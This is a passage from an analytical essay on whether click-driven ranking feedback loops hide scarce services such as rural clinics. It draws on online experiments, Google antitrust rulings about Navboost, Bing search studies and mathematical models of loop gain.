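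*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarizes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly added a positive or negative vote to some of more than 100,000 new comments on a site similar to Reddit. An added positive vote attracted more positive votes. An added negative vote attracted more negative votes, but also enough positive votes to cancel its effect. Users seem to have noticed comments that had been rated unfairly and voted to correct their scores. This kind of correction dampens the feedback loop, but only if people see the comment.

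In 2014, van de Rijt and colleagues tested what happens when success comes by luck. They chose 200 new projects on the fundraising site Kickstarter that had not yet received any money, and donated to a random half of them. *Unique online experiments find success really does breed success* reports that 70% of the projects that received a gift went on to attract other donors, compared with 39% of those that did not. Doubling the gift did not double the later success. In the university's account of the work, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), Soong Moon Kang of University College London adds that help has a much greater effect on those who start with very little.

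If listings behave like Kickstarter projects, going from no engagement to a little matters far more than going from a little to a lot. A clinic that nobody has clicked on would then be at a serious disadvantage, but a modest amount of extra exposure might be enough to overcome it. Even among the projects that received no gift, 39% still found a donor.

Petitions showed a weaker effect. The 2014 study gave some online petitions extra signatures and found no significant difference in how many people signed later. In *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test with 400 petitions that were much more alike and a wider range of added signatures. This time, more early signatures led to more later ones, but the effect was small. A donor choosing among unknown projects may take earlier donations as a sign of quality, whereas people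 usually know whether they agree with a petition. Someone looking for a specific medical service is probably more like a petition reader than a donor, as long as she can see the clinic's listing.

### The college rankings

O'Neil's best-known example of a ranking that changes what it measures is the list of American colleges published by *U.S. News & World Report*. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, she explains that the magazine could not measure educational quality directly, so it used substitutes such as applicants' test scores and colleges' acceptance rates. About a quarter of the score came from the opinions of officials at other colleges. In her account, a college that ranked badly lost reputation, and then good students and professors avoided it and donors gave less. This damaged the things the ranking measured, so the college ranked lower the next time.

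Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, found that when *U.S. News* ranked a college one place higher, the college received about 1% more applications. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, differences in the colleges' underlying quality had no such effect, even though readers could see the data and the method for calculating the ranks.

This supports O'Neil's claim that rank affects use, but gives less support to the idea of a spiral. If a college that accepts half of its applicants rises by one place and gets 1% more applications, its acceptance rate falls from 50% to about 49.5%, assuming it makes the same number of offers. The acceptance rate was only one of many parts of the score, so a change this small would rarely be enough to gain another place. The effect through applications would therefore shrink with each round. Professors, donors and the opinions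 of other colleges would have to drive most of O'Neil's spiral, and the 1% figure covers none of them.

A college rank also differs from a place on a map because families read the rank as an expert judgment of quality. A college ranked 90th is still on the list for anyone to find, so families don't conclude from its low rank that it doesn't exist.

### What people conclude from a short list

The clinic version of the loop depends on people concluding from a short list that there is nowhere to go. But they could also use a clinic less simply because they never noticed it or because they took its low ranking as a sign of poor quality. The experiments above are mostly about whether people notice an item, and participants were not asked what they thought a short list meant.

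Ursu came closest to separating belief from effort. Expedia often placed an ad for an unnamed discount hotel in the fifth position, which pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth without changing its rank among the hotels. People clicked on it less when this happened. They had no new reason to think badly of the hotel, so Ursu attributes the drop to the extra effort of reaching it. Her test shows that effort matters even when expectations stay the same, but it does not rule out an effect of expectations. The test also concerns beliefs about how good a hotel is rather than whether hotels exist, since anyone searching for hotels in a city already knows that it has some.

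Searches from underserved areas offer some indirect evidence. *Leveraging Symptom Search Data to Understand Disparities in US Mental Health Care* (Rochford, Pendse and colleagues, 2023) compared Google searches about symptoms from 2017 to 2021 in counties that the federal government designates as short of mental health professionals with those in other counties. About 113 million Americans live in shortage areas, which are often rural and poor.

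Mental health topics made up 13.4% of symptom searches in the shortage counties and 15.1% in the others. People in shortage areas searched more for broad terms such as "anxiety", "fatigue" and "headache", and less for specific ones such as "psychosis" and "binge eating". Searches related to suicide made up 0.05% of the total in shortage areas and 0.10% elsewhere, although suicide rates are higher in shortage areas.

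These figures are consistent with people having learned that searching for help is pointless, but also with several other explanations. Someone who has never seen a psychiatrist is less likely to know the clinical name for a problem, and Rochford and colleagues suggest that some communities describe distress in terms missing from the researchers' list of topics. The data cover searches about symptoms, so a search for "therapist near me" would not count. The figures are also proportions, so the share for mental health can fall because people search more about physical illness.

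Counties varied a lot around these averages. All ten counties with the lowest share of mental health searches were full or partial shortage areas, but so were seven of the ten with the highest. Several counties in the second group, including Boulder in Colorado and Tompkins in New York, have large universities, so the number of students may matter more than the number of therapists. Google also withheld data for 105 thinly populated counties to protect privacy, and 103 of them were shortage areas. The data are therefore missing for the places where a search is most likely to find nothing.

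The study suggests that scarcity could also affect results by changing what people type, without any change in how the software ranks professionals. If people who have little contact with professionals use vaguer words, the search engine may be less likely to show them one. Somebody who types "headache" will probably see pages about painkillers, even if the cause is depression and there is a counselor nearby.

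Neither the search data nor the experiments show whether people who get few results decide that nothing is available. A direct test would be to vary how many listings people see for a service, then ask whether they think they could get it and what they would do next.

Many people who urgently need a service will probably keep looking when a search shows them few results. The inconvenience that Ursu valued at $1.92 may stop someone from comparing another hotel, but it is trivial compared with an unwanted pregnancy or severe depression. People in urgent need can look in other ways, and those who know that a service exists somewhere may search further away if a map shows none nearby. If most people respond like this, showing few results has only a weak effect on use of the services that matter most.

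It is hard to tell how many people persist by studying only those who succeed. The Nebraska survey that Mejova and colleagues cite covered only women who had had an abortion, so it missed anyone who gave up. Persistence also depends on more than need. A second search takes almost no time or money, but a trip of several hundred miles takes money and time off work, and a person with depression may have little energy to search again or travel.

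A patient who persists can also get care without helping the clinic's listing. Suppose a woman sees no clinic on the map, asks her doctor, and gets an appointment at the clinic the map left out. Google records no click or call from its results page. Unless the company learns of her visit in some other way, such as from a review or her phone's location, its records look the same as if she had given up.

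## Do search engines lower results that get little engagement?

If people do use a clinic less because they rarely see it, this affects the next searcher only if the ranking system takes the low use into account. In Nieman Lab's *It's not just a social media problem* (2021), Chirag Shah, who studies search and recommendation at the University of Washington, says that a search engine gives a link more weight for a query when enough people who type that query click the link. The link moves up, and its higher position brings it more clicks.

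Shah's evidence came from outside Google. In 2018 a false story about a deadly new spider spread on Facebook, and many people looked it up. He and his colleagues examined Google's top 100 results for "new deadly spider" from the first week and found mostly misinformation based on the original post. Clicks may have kept those pages at the top, but the pages also matched the query closely, and there can't have been many others on the subject that early. An antitrust case has since made some of Google's internal documents and testimony public, so the search results are no longer the only evidence.

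### What the antitrust case revealed

In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Part of the case concerned whether Google's huge number of users gave it data that competitors could not get, so he had to establish what Google does with that data.

He returned to the subject in the court's September 2025 *Memorandum Opinion* on remedies. The opinion describes user-side data as what Google collects when it pairs a person's query with the response. This includes which result the person clicked, how long the pointer hovered over a link, and whether and how quickly the person came back from a page. A quick return suggests that the page disappointed them.

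Google feeds this data into a system called Navboost, which records the web pages people clicked after each query. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, described it in his testimony as a memorization system and "just a giant table". If many people who type "clinic open on Sunday" choose the same page, Navboost stores that pairing, and Google can use it when somebody types those words again. A related system, Glue, covers the other features of the results page, such as images and maps. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, an amount of data that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. Before 2017, Google used 18 months of data.

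Clicks affect how Google ranks web pages, and the evidence that a poor response counts against a page is nearly as direct. According to an internal document quoted in the 2024 opinion, Google assumes a page is good if people react well to it, and "If the reaction is negative, it is probably bad." The document calls this account grossly simplified.

But the suspected loop depends mostly on pages that get no reaction because hardly anyone sees them. The opinions explain much less about how Google treats pages with no reaction than about how it treats pages with a bad one.

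Engagement also matters before ranking begins. Google uses data about the popularity of websites to decide how often to revisit each one and update its stored copy. It might therefore take longer to pick up a new service at a clinic with a rarely visited website than at a competitor with a more popular one.

Newer parts of Google's software can help pages that have little click data. Lehman testified that Google developed systems such as RankBrain and RankEmbed partly to "fill holes" in that data. They estimate from the meaning of the words whether a page suits a query. A page about "medication abortion" could match a search for "abortion pill" even if nobody had ever made that search and clicked that page. RankEmbed learns from a portion of 70 days of search records and from scores that human raters give to results. It produces better results than earlier models with a hundredth as much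 data. Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, testified that it helped particularly with unusual queries.

These systems should weaken the loop, because a page can rank well for a query before anyone has clicked it. But engagement still affects ranking. Google trains these systems partly on clicks, so they could learn to prefer the kinds of pages people already choose. At the time of the 2023 trial, Google was also still using Navboost alongside them. Lehman expected user data to matter less in five or ten years but still to have a role.

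Later rulings have left the findings about clicks in place. The final judgment, explained in a further *Memorandum Opinion* from the same court (December 2025), requires Google to share some user-side data with competitors. MLex (2026) reported in May that Mehta had refused to pause this requirement during Google's appeal because any sharing was still months away. A technical committee had yet to recommend how often Google must provide the data and which companies should receive it, according to an *Order* from the US District Court for the District of Columbia the same month (2026). In October, Google asked an appeals court to reverse the monopoly finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides wanted a hearing as soon as December 9.

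Even if the judgment is upheld, it will probably not reveal how Google scores clinics. Competitors would receive records of searches and clicks but not the formulas Google applies to them, and they would need permission to share the records.

### Rare searches and small places

A ranking system that learns from clicks has the least data on searches that few people make, which the court called long-tail queries. A Google document cited in the remedies opinion estimates that these make up about a third of all searches and 90% of all distinct queries. Local queries, whose best answer depends on where the person is, also tend to be in the long tail. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, testified that even a small change of location can alter the right results dramatically.

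Google is better at rare queries partly because it receives more of them. An economist working for the government examined 3.7 million different phrases typed into Google or Bing during one week. Of these, 93% were typed only into Google and 4.8% only into Bing. Witnesses from Microsoft and DuckDuckGo said their search engines struggled with rare queries because so many of them were new.

The judge concluded that this shortage of data can hold a search engine back or even cause a "downward spiral", in which poor results drive users away, the company collects less data, and the results get no better. This reinforcing loop operates between companies, so the finding does not show that clinics listed on Google face a similar one. If anything, Google's own results should suffer less from sparse data than those of any other search engine.

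Whether a search for a clinic counts as rare depends on how Google groups its records. People across the country often search for "abortion clinic near me", but a rural county may have only a handful of such searches a month. If Google combines clicks from the whole country, it has plenty of them, but they mostly show what suited people elsewhere. Separate records for each county would be relevant but contain hardly any clicks.

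Google records users' locations and uses them to customize results, so it could pool clicks locally, over a wide area, or somewhere in between. The opinions do not explain how widely it pools them when it ranks local services. Pooling over a wide area might help explain why Perreault and colleagues found one Florida county's elections website mostly in searches from other states, though they did not test this.

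### Counts, rates and cautious rates

Even if engagement affects rank, scarcity does not have to hurt a listing. It depends on how the software turns clicks into a score. Suppose that Google has shown listing A 20 times and people have clicked it 4 times. It has shown listing B 2,000 times, with 300 clicks. Here are three simple ways to compare them:

| Way of scoring | Listing A | Listing B | Higher score |
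|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks | 4 | 300 | B |
| Clicks per showing | 20% | 15% | A |
| Cautious rate | 11.7% | 14.8% | B |

Scoring by the number of clicks is the worst rule for underserved areas. Listing A could never win in a place where few people search, however much those people liked it. This rule also comes closest to the loop that Mejova and colleagues described, because any drop in use lowers the score.

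Scoring listings by clicks per showing removes this disadvantage. If half of the people around listing A stop searching because they think it is pointless, the listing might get 2 clicks from 10 showings instead of 4 from 20, but its rate is still 20%. Its score falls only if a larger share of the people who see it pass over it, which might happen if they took its low position as a sign of poor quality. A low position also reduces clicks directly, so a fair comparison would have to allow for where each listing appeared.

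The simple rate is unreliable after only 20 showings. If listing A were really average, with a 10% chance of a click each time, it would still get 4 or more clicks in about 13% of cases. A search engine that compares millions of listings this way would put many lucky ones at the top. Luck cannot plausibly explain listing B's record, because an average listing would get about 200 clicks from 2,000 showings and almost never 300.

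The cautious rate deals with this by pulling each listing toward the average until there is enough evidence to do otherwise. In the table, the software adds 100 imaginary showings to each listing's record, and 10 of them, the average proportion, lead to a click:

- Listing A: (4 + 10) / (20 + 100) = 11.7%
- Listing B: (300 + 10) / (2,000 + 100) = 14.8%

The 100 imaginary showings outweigh listing A's 20 real ones but barely affect listing B's rate. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking luck for quality, and it protects some listings with little data. For example, a listing with no clicks from 20 showings has a simple rate of zero but a cautious rate of 8.3%, so a bad start does not ruin its ranking.

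This harms listings that are better than average but have rarely been shown. If listing A really has a 20% click rate, it needs about 91 showings to overtake listing B. That might take a day or two in a city, but it would take about a year and a half in a county where five people a month search for the service.

Listing A might never overtake listing B if the software also forgets old data. Suppose it kept 13 months of records, as Navboost does. At five showings a month, listing A would never have more than 65 on record, and with 13 clicks its cautious rate would be 13.9%. If people kept behaving the same way, listing A would stay below listing B permanently and nothing in the data would look wrong, even though people who see A are a third more likely to click it than people who see B are to click B.

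A search engine's designers choose how much caution to apply. With 10 imaginary showings instead of 100, listing A would rank higher, by 16.7% to 15.0%. The court record does not show whether Navboost uses counts, rates or something more complicated, or whether Google adjusts for places with few searches. The opinions therefore show that engagement can change a web page's ranking, but not whether listings in thinly populated areas are at a disadvantage.

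### How much do sparse data worsen results?

Google argued at the trial that additional data soon becomes much less useful, so a search engine with far fewer users could do nearly as well. Its expert, Edward Fox, tested this by retraining several of Google's ranking systems, including Navboost, on roughly the amount of data that Bing has. He then ran them on a sample of searches from phones and had people rate the results. Fox concluded that the difference in the amount of data explained only 2.9% of the gap in quality between Google and Bing.

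Mehta gave the experiment little weight. In his 2024 opinion, he reasoned that Google would have an obvious reason to save money by storing less data if it could manage with so much less, yet it had not followed up on Fox's result, and senior employees had never heard of it. He also noted that Google had used years of abundant data to design the systems Fox was testing. He accepted that more data brings diminishing returns at some point, but found it "far from established" where that point is.

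The judge's first argument is suggestive, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the experiment. The dispute also matters less for scarce services. Bing has an enormous amount of data by ordinary standards, so Fox's result is weak evidence about a query with ten clicks. An average over many searches can also hide a serious loss on a few rare ones.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence from Bing's search records in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. More than 38.7% of searches on Bing over 12 months were for queries that people had typed fewer than 100 times. To see how the quality of results changes as data builds up, the researchers took 43,991 queries with no recorded searches in the previous year and followed them for another year. They measured quality by how often people clicked the top result.

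Allcott and colleagues relied on moments when Bing changed its top result, because a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The people who search for something early can differ from those who search later. On the day of a news event, for example, people may want to read about it, while someone searching a month later may only want to check the date and not click at all. Clicks rose after Bing changed its top result, which suggests that it was learning to pick better results. The method assumes that extra data affects clicks only by changing which results appear and in what order.

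The researchers estimated that if Bing had Google's data, people would click the top result on 24.8% of searches instead of 23.5%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. They have ties to both companies. Microsoft supplied the records, three of the five researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

An improvement of 1.3 percentage points is small and fits Google's position better than the court's. But the total matters less here than how the gains change as data accumulates. Allcott and colleagues found a roughly logarithmic relationship between the number of searches and the quality of results, so going from 10 searches to 100 improves the results about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each additional search helps most when there have been very few. Google can therefore be right that more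 data would do little for a popular query, even if the lack of data badly harms the results for a rare one. Douglas Oard, another expert at the trial, testified that a search engine with very little data improves faster and faster at first, before the gains slow down.

Neither study measured the searches that matter most for the suspected loop. Allcott and colleagues counted how often people typed the same words but did not separate the searches by place, so "abortion clinic near me" would not count as rare in their data even if only one person in a county had ever typed it. Their measure also cannot show that a clinic is missing from the results, because someone who doesn't know it exists may be satisfied with the top result and click it.

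Users might not put much pressure on a search engine to fix such problems. In the field experiment, Allcott and colleagues used a browser extension to reverse the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of the people they had paid to switch to it. These people rated Bing's results as less relevant, but Bing's share of their searches fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The true drop could be as large as 9 points. Still, if reversing every page of results reduces Bing's share so little, one missing clinic is unlikely to have a noticeable effect. This weakens O'Neil's argument that bad recommendations soon reduce engagement, which companies then notice and correct.

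### What Google discloses about location results

Navboost concerns ordinary web results. For the businesses listed beside the map, the main public source on ranking is Google's help page for business owners, which gives relevance, distance and popularity as the main factors. Relevance is how well a listing matches the search, distance is how far the business is from the searcher, and popularity, which Google also calls prominence, is how well known the business is. Popularity depends partly on how many websites link to the business and how many reviews it has, and Google tells owners that more reviews and positive ratings can help them rank higher.

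Google openly acknowledges that reviews, which are a form of engagement, affect location results. Its wording also suggests that the number of reviews matters in itself. A clinic that treats 300 patients a year will collect fewer reviews than one that treats 5,000, even if its patients are equally satisfied and equally willing to write one.

Distance limits how much a small clinic is hurt by having few reviews, because larger clinics may be hundreds of miles away and so seldom compete with it for the same place on a map. It competes mainly with nearby businesses, which draw their reviews from the same small population. Abortion clinics in the 2019 audit typically had more reviews than the crisis pregnancy centers and general clinics that appeared on the maps. Distance can also work against an abortion clinic, as it may have in Joplin, where the nearest one was 70 miles away. Google writes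 in its newsletter for businesses that a place farther away is sometimes the perfect fit, but it doesn't explain how much prominence or relevance makes up for the extra distance.

The help page does not mention clicks, calls or requests for directions. Google might ignore these signals in local results or simply not disclose them, since it keeps the details of the algorithm confidential. The remedies opinion shows that Google has the data, because Glue records when a map appears and what people click on the results page. According to an internal document, queries also improve Google's information about places, and so its local search. None of this establishes that a clinic with few clicks drops lower in the map results.

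The same opinion suggests an indirect way that low use could hurt a listing. Google gets facts such as opening hours mainly from businesses and other suppliers, and witnesses testified that businesses have more reason to send this information to Google than to smaller search engines because Google brings them more customers. By the same logic, a clinic that gets hardly any patients through Google has little reason to keep its listing up to date. Google's help page warns that businesses with incomplete or inaccurate information are less likely to appear, so the clinic's listing could become outdated and rank lower even if the software didn't count clicks. This is only a possibility, and a clinic short of patients might instead work harder on its listing.

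### How well supported is this step?

The evidence is strongest for web pages. Google's documents and sworn testimony show that the company has used clicks in ranking for many years. A clinic's website also appears among the ordinary results, so Navboost could affect it even if clicks don't affect the map. It is less certain that a page falls because few people saw it, and there is no direct evidence that this happens to pages serving thinly populated areas.

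The evidence only partly supports this step for location results, where Mejova and colleagues suggested the loop. More reviews can help a listing, so having few can presumably hurt it. The size of that effect, the role of clicks and the area over which Google combines its data are unknown. The evidence about Navboost concerns a different part of the results page, so it does not prove that Google pushes clinics with little engagement out of the map results.

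Low engagement almost certainly can push an item down in a recommendation feed, because feeds are usually designed to respond to engagement. On Reddit, users' votes help determine where a post appears, and the researchers who ran Music Lab sorted songs by downloads in the second version of their experiment. But a feed can replace a neglected post with thousands of others that its users might enjoy just as much, so it is a poor guide to searches where only one clinic meets the user's need.

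## When does such a loop run away, and when does it settle?

Even if all four links exist, a clinic's exposure can level off before the clinic disappears. This happens when each round of the loop passes on only part of the previous loss. The outcome depends on the loop gain, which measures how strongly a small gap in exposure carries over to the next round. The gap shrinks if the gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

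### Two listings and one number

The simplest model has two equally useful listings that share all the exposure. One starts with 10% and the other with 90%, so the odds are 1 to 9. In each round, people use the listings and the software updates its scores. The new odds are the old odds raised to a power *a*, called the loop gain.

| Loop gain | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
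| 0.5 | 10% | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.2% | 0.015% | 0.000002% |

With a gain of 0.5, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3 after one round, and the neglected listing soon has nearly even odds. With a gain of 2, they become 1 to 81, and the listing has practically disappeared after two rounds. With a gain of exactly 1, the odds don't change, so an unfair start persists.

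The gain combines the strength of every link. Suppose that halving a listing's exposure halves its clicks, which halves its score, which halves its exposure the next time. The gain is then 1. Software that scores listings by their number of clicks could easily work like this. If the software scores them by clicks per showing and corrects for position, exposure doesn't affect the score and the gain is 0. A gain above 1 requires at least one link where a change produces a more than proportional change in the next quantity, for instance because nearly everybody clicks the top result.

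If one listing is twice as useful as the other, its odds get an extra doubling in every round. With a gain of 0.5, each round's odds are twice the square root of the previous round's, so they settle at 4 to 1, and the listing gets four times the exposure for being twice as useful. The odds settle at 16 to 1 with a gain of 0.75, and at 1,024 to 1 with a gain of 0.9. A stable loop can therefore leave a listing half as useful as its competitor with less than a thousandth of the exposure.

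An audit of a settled loop would find a constant gap, as it would if the results exaggerated scarcity for a reason unrelated to clicks. However, a one-time correction would not last. If somebody reset the 4-to-1 odds to a fair 2 to 1 without changing the software, the odds would rise to 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7 to 1 over the next three rounds.

With a gain of 2, the more useful listing wins only if it starts with more than a third of the exposure. If it starts with 10%, its share drops to 2.4% and then to 0.12%.

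*Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (Maldonado and colleagues, 2015) proves similar results for a more realistic market, in which customers arrive one at a time. The chance that the next purchase is a given product depends on its quality, the visibility of its place on the page, and its past market share raised to a power *r*. If *r* is below 1, the market always ends up with the same shares, in proportion to (quality × visibility) raised to the power 1/(1 − *r*). The 4 to 1 ratio comes from this formula. If *r* is exactly 1, the product with the highest quality times visibility takes the whole market. If *r* is above 1, one product typically takes the whole market, and early luck helps decide which.

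Visibility multiplies quality in the formula, so doubling a product's visibility helps it as much as doubling its quality. These proofs assume that the order on the page never changes, so *r* covers only how customers respond to popularity. A ranking system that also reorders the page by popularity adds another link to the feedback loop.

### Fourth place on a map with three places

The model so far gives every listing some exposure, but the maps in the 2019 audit had only three places. A listing outside those places gets no exposure from the map, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Here are four equally useful listings with a gain of 0.5, which would normally close the gaps between them:

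| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Next round, all four on the map | 33% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Next round, only three on the map | 39% | 34% | 27% | 0% |
| In the end, all four on the map | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| In the end, only three on the map | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

With the cut-off, the same dampening loop equalizes exposure among A, B and C but does nothing for D. Researchers who looked only at listings on the map would see exposure becoming fairer each month.

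D's score may have been only slightly lower than C's. At the edge of the map, a tiny difference in score determines whether D is shown at all, even if the gain is low everywhere else. D can return only with help from outside the loop, such as one of the others closing, patients leaving reviews after finding D some other way, or the company deliberately trying it out.

The listings at the top may also have got there by chance. An appendix to *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) models software that shows only the most-clicked items, in order of clicks, to users who respond only to position. If people click the first of two items in 40% of searches and the second in 20%, and the first is one click ahead, the chance that the second ever draws level is 20/40, or one half. The same odds apply after every swap, so the items eventually stop swapping places. Either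 item is equally likely to end up on top, and an item outside the initial selection is never shown.

*Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (2019) contains a more general theorem. If a higher-ranked item has a larger expected gain in each round than a lower-ranked one, the ranking almost surely stops changing at some point. No item has to take everything for this to happen, and the shares can settle at moderate levels while the ranking stays wrong.

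### Software, users and suppliers

Tennenholtz and colleagues describe three sources of popularity bias. Software can cause it by treating popularity as a stand-in for quality. Users can cause it because they take popularity as a sign of quality or because they enjoy what others enjoy, such as a film they can discuss with friends. Suppliers' resources can also cause it, since a popular supplier earns more, gets more practice and may actually become better.

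For clinics, the effect on suppliers may matter most in the long run. A clinic with few patients may cut its hours or lose experienced staff. People would then have good reason to prefer another clinic, and even software that measured quality perfectly would rank the first one lower. Correcting the clicks for position would not help, because the clinic itself would be worse.

A good item that is fairly well known can attract exactly the same clicks as a slightly worse item that is better known. Once their popularity has stopped growing, more data can't show which is better. Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove that every ranking method fails on some problem of this kind, and that the total loss to users keeps growing in proportion to the number of searches.

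They also offer a solution. If users differ enough in how quality and popularity affect their choices, a method that includes exploration can separate the two effects, and the average loss per search shrinks toward zero. Their model describes recommendation, and they leave open how far it applies to search engines.

### Software that learns from its own recommendations

*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that when software repeatedly retrains on people's reactions to its own suggestions, exposure keeps shifting toward what they were already more likely to see. The paper studies a program that recommends papers for researchers to cite. Suppose a machine learning researcher has a 90% chance of noticing a relevant paper in her own field and a 60% chance of noticing one in physics, and she cites 80% of the relevant papers she notices in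 either field. The records then show that she cites 72% of the relevant papers in her own field and 48% of those in physics, so the physics papers look less relevant even though they are equally useful to her.

If the program recommends papers in proportion to the citations it records, the odds against physics grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, so an even split becomes almost 58 to 1 after ten rounds. In the two-listing model, this is a gain of exactly 1 with a constant push in one direction.

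The proof depends on how the program scores each field. In another of their examples, it makes 60 recommendations from one field, which researchers cite 80% of the time, and 40 from another, which they cite 40% of the time, producing 48 and 16 citations. The program divides both numbers by the total of 100 recommendations and splits the next round in proportion, 75 to 25. The round after that is about 86 to 14. If it divided 48 by 60 and 16 by 40 instead, it would recover the true citation rates and recommend the fields 2 to 1 in every round. The split runs away because the program scores fields by citation counts rather than rates, and it is not publicly known whether Google scores clinics by counts.

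Gupta and colleagues propose correcting for each paper's chance of being noticed. In a simulation with 410 papers, the share of recommendations from a researcher's own field rose over time without the correction and stayed stable with it. But under their formula, the corrected loop still amplifies differences in relevance. If one field is 10% more relevant than another, the odds in its favor grow by 10% each round. From an even start, they would reach 117 to 1 after 50 rounds, which seems out of proportion to such a small difference.

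### Police patrols

Predictive policing software has the same problem with missing data, because officers discover crimes only where it sends them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains red balls for one neighborhood and black balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send their only officer to the matching neighborhood. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that color.

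When both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the police never find this out. The split of patrols settles at a random value, and the starting balls determine how likely each value is. With one ball of each color at the start, every final split is equally likely. With 100 of each, the final split will probably be between 43% and 57%. Early chance events therefore affect places with little data much more, which is a reason to worry about thinly populated areas even when the gain is no higher there.

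A small real difference is enough to make the loop run away. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one neighborhood and 11% of visits to another, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. Ensign and colleagues also used data from Oakland, California, where estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to one of two areas, but their simulation eventually sent all of them there.

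Residents also report crimes, and these reports do not depend on where the officer went. The researchers conclude that reports weaken the loop but cannot remove it. If reports and discoveries get equal weight in the example with 10% and 11%, then by their formula the second neighborhood gets 53.6% of patrols instead of all of them. The right share would be 52.4%. This assumes that people report crimes at the true rate, and in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, the loop remained a problem even with many reports.

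For a clinic, the counterpart is a patient who comes through a doctor or a friend and then writes a review. Her review adds to the clinic's record even though she didn't find the clinic on the map. A service that people can find only through search lacks this protection.

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to one of two neighborhoods, the police discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. The remaining records reflect the crime rates, and in the simulations the patrols moved to about the right split. A search engine could reweight clicks in much the same way, since it knows what it showed. But the method only works if every neighborhood gets at least a few visits, so it can't help a clinic that never appears on the map and therefore gets no clicks.

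### People who stop using the service

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop that drives away users, whereas the models above describe listings that lose exposure. A company trains its software to make as few errors as possible on average, so the software serves large groups best. People in a smaller group get worse results, and some leave. The group then supplies less of the data for the next version, which serves it even worse.

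Their stability condition extends the loop gain to several groups. It is based on how a small change in each group's size affects every group's size in the next round. The change dies out if the largest such effect (technically, the largest eigenvalue, ignoring its sign) is below 1, and grows if it is above 1.

Even a fair system can be unstable. If half of a service's users want its only setting at −1 and half want it at 1, the best compromise is 0, which treats both groups equally. Hashimoto and colleagues show that, if users leave quickly enough when the setting doesn't suit them, any slight imbalance eventually moves the setting all the way to one group's preference. They also simulated a classifier that began with similar accuracy for two groups of equal size. In most runs, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

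Their remedy gives more weight during training to the cases that the software handles worst, and it does not need to know who belongs to which group. They tested it on a program that suggests the next word while someone types. A thousand online workers copied tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English, then rated the program and answered whether they would keep using it. With the remedy, median satisfaction with the African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would keep using the program rose from 70% to 85%. The researchers calculated the later rounds from these survey answers and did not observe workers actually leaving.

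Rural searchers could be such a group, but people may not leave search engines readily enough. When Allcott and colleagues reversed Bing's results for people who had switched to it, few seem to have left. Someone who fails to find a clinic will probably still use Google to check the weather. But she may stop searching for clinics, and then the search engine gets fewer clicks from people in her position.

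### Search engines and less popular websites

Other researchers have found reasons to expect the opposite of a runaway loop. In *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) set out to measure a feared vicious cycle and concluded that search worked against it. In the early 2000s, many people feared that Google would entrench popular websites, because it ranked pages partly by the number of links to them, people mostly visited highly ranked pages, and they would then link to the pages they had found.

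The researchers first predicted that if people only followed links at random, a page with ten times as many links would get about ten times as many visits. For search, they combined two relationships. A page's average rank improved with its number of links raised to a power of about 1.1, and clicks fell with rank raised to a power of about 1.63, according to records from the search engine AltaVista. Multiplying the powers gives about 1.8, so ten times the links should bring roughly 63 times the visits. If links then grew in proportion to visits, the loop gain would be 1.8 and the web would tend toward monopoly.

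The researchers then compared links and visits for 28,164 websites. Ten times the links brought less than ten times the visits. Popular sites had a smaller advantage than if people had followed links at random, and a much smaller one than the vicious cycle implied.

Their explanation is that queries are specific. A page with few links would rank far down a list of the entire web, but a search lists only the pages that match the query. If only 15 pages match, an obscure page can easily be among the first ten. Most queries matched a tiny fraction of the web, and when the researchers added the actual distribution of the number of results per query to their model, it reproduced the pattern in the data. This effect should help searches for a scarce service, because few listings match them.

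The evidence has gaps. The data on visits came from people who had installed a toolbar from the company Alexa, and included every visit, whether or not it came from a search. The study compared these visits with a model of random surfing, since nobody could observe the same web without search engines. It also compared different sites over one period, and did not follow neglected sites to see whether they recovered. The researchers' model ranks pages by their links and leaves out clicks, which Google also uses. I trust the explanation about specific queries more than the claim that search engines are egalitarian in general.

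### When a scarce kind of result gets more clicks

Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, argue that being scarce can be an advantage. In their model, the software ranks 20 items by clicks, and each item belongs to one of two classes, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news. Some users prefer one class, some prefer the other, and the rest click mostly on whatever is near the top. If only three items are left-leaning, the users who prefer left-leaning news all click on those three, while those who prefer right-leaning news spread their clicks over the other 17. The three items rise to the top, where they also collect clicks from users who have no preference.

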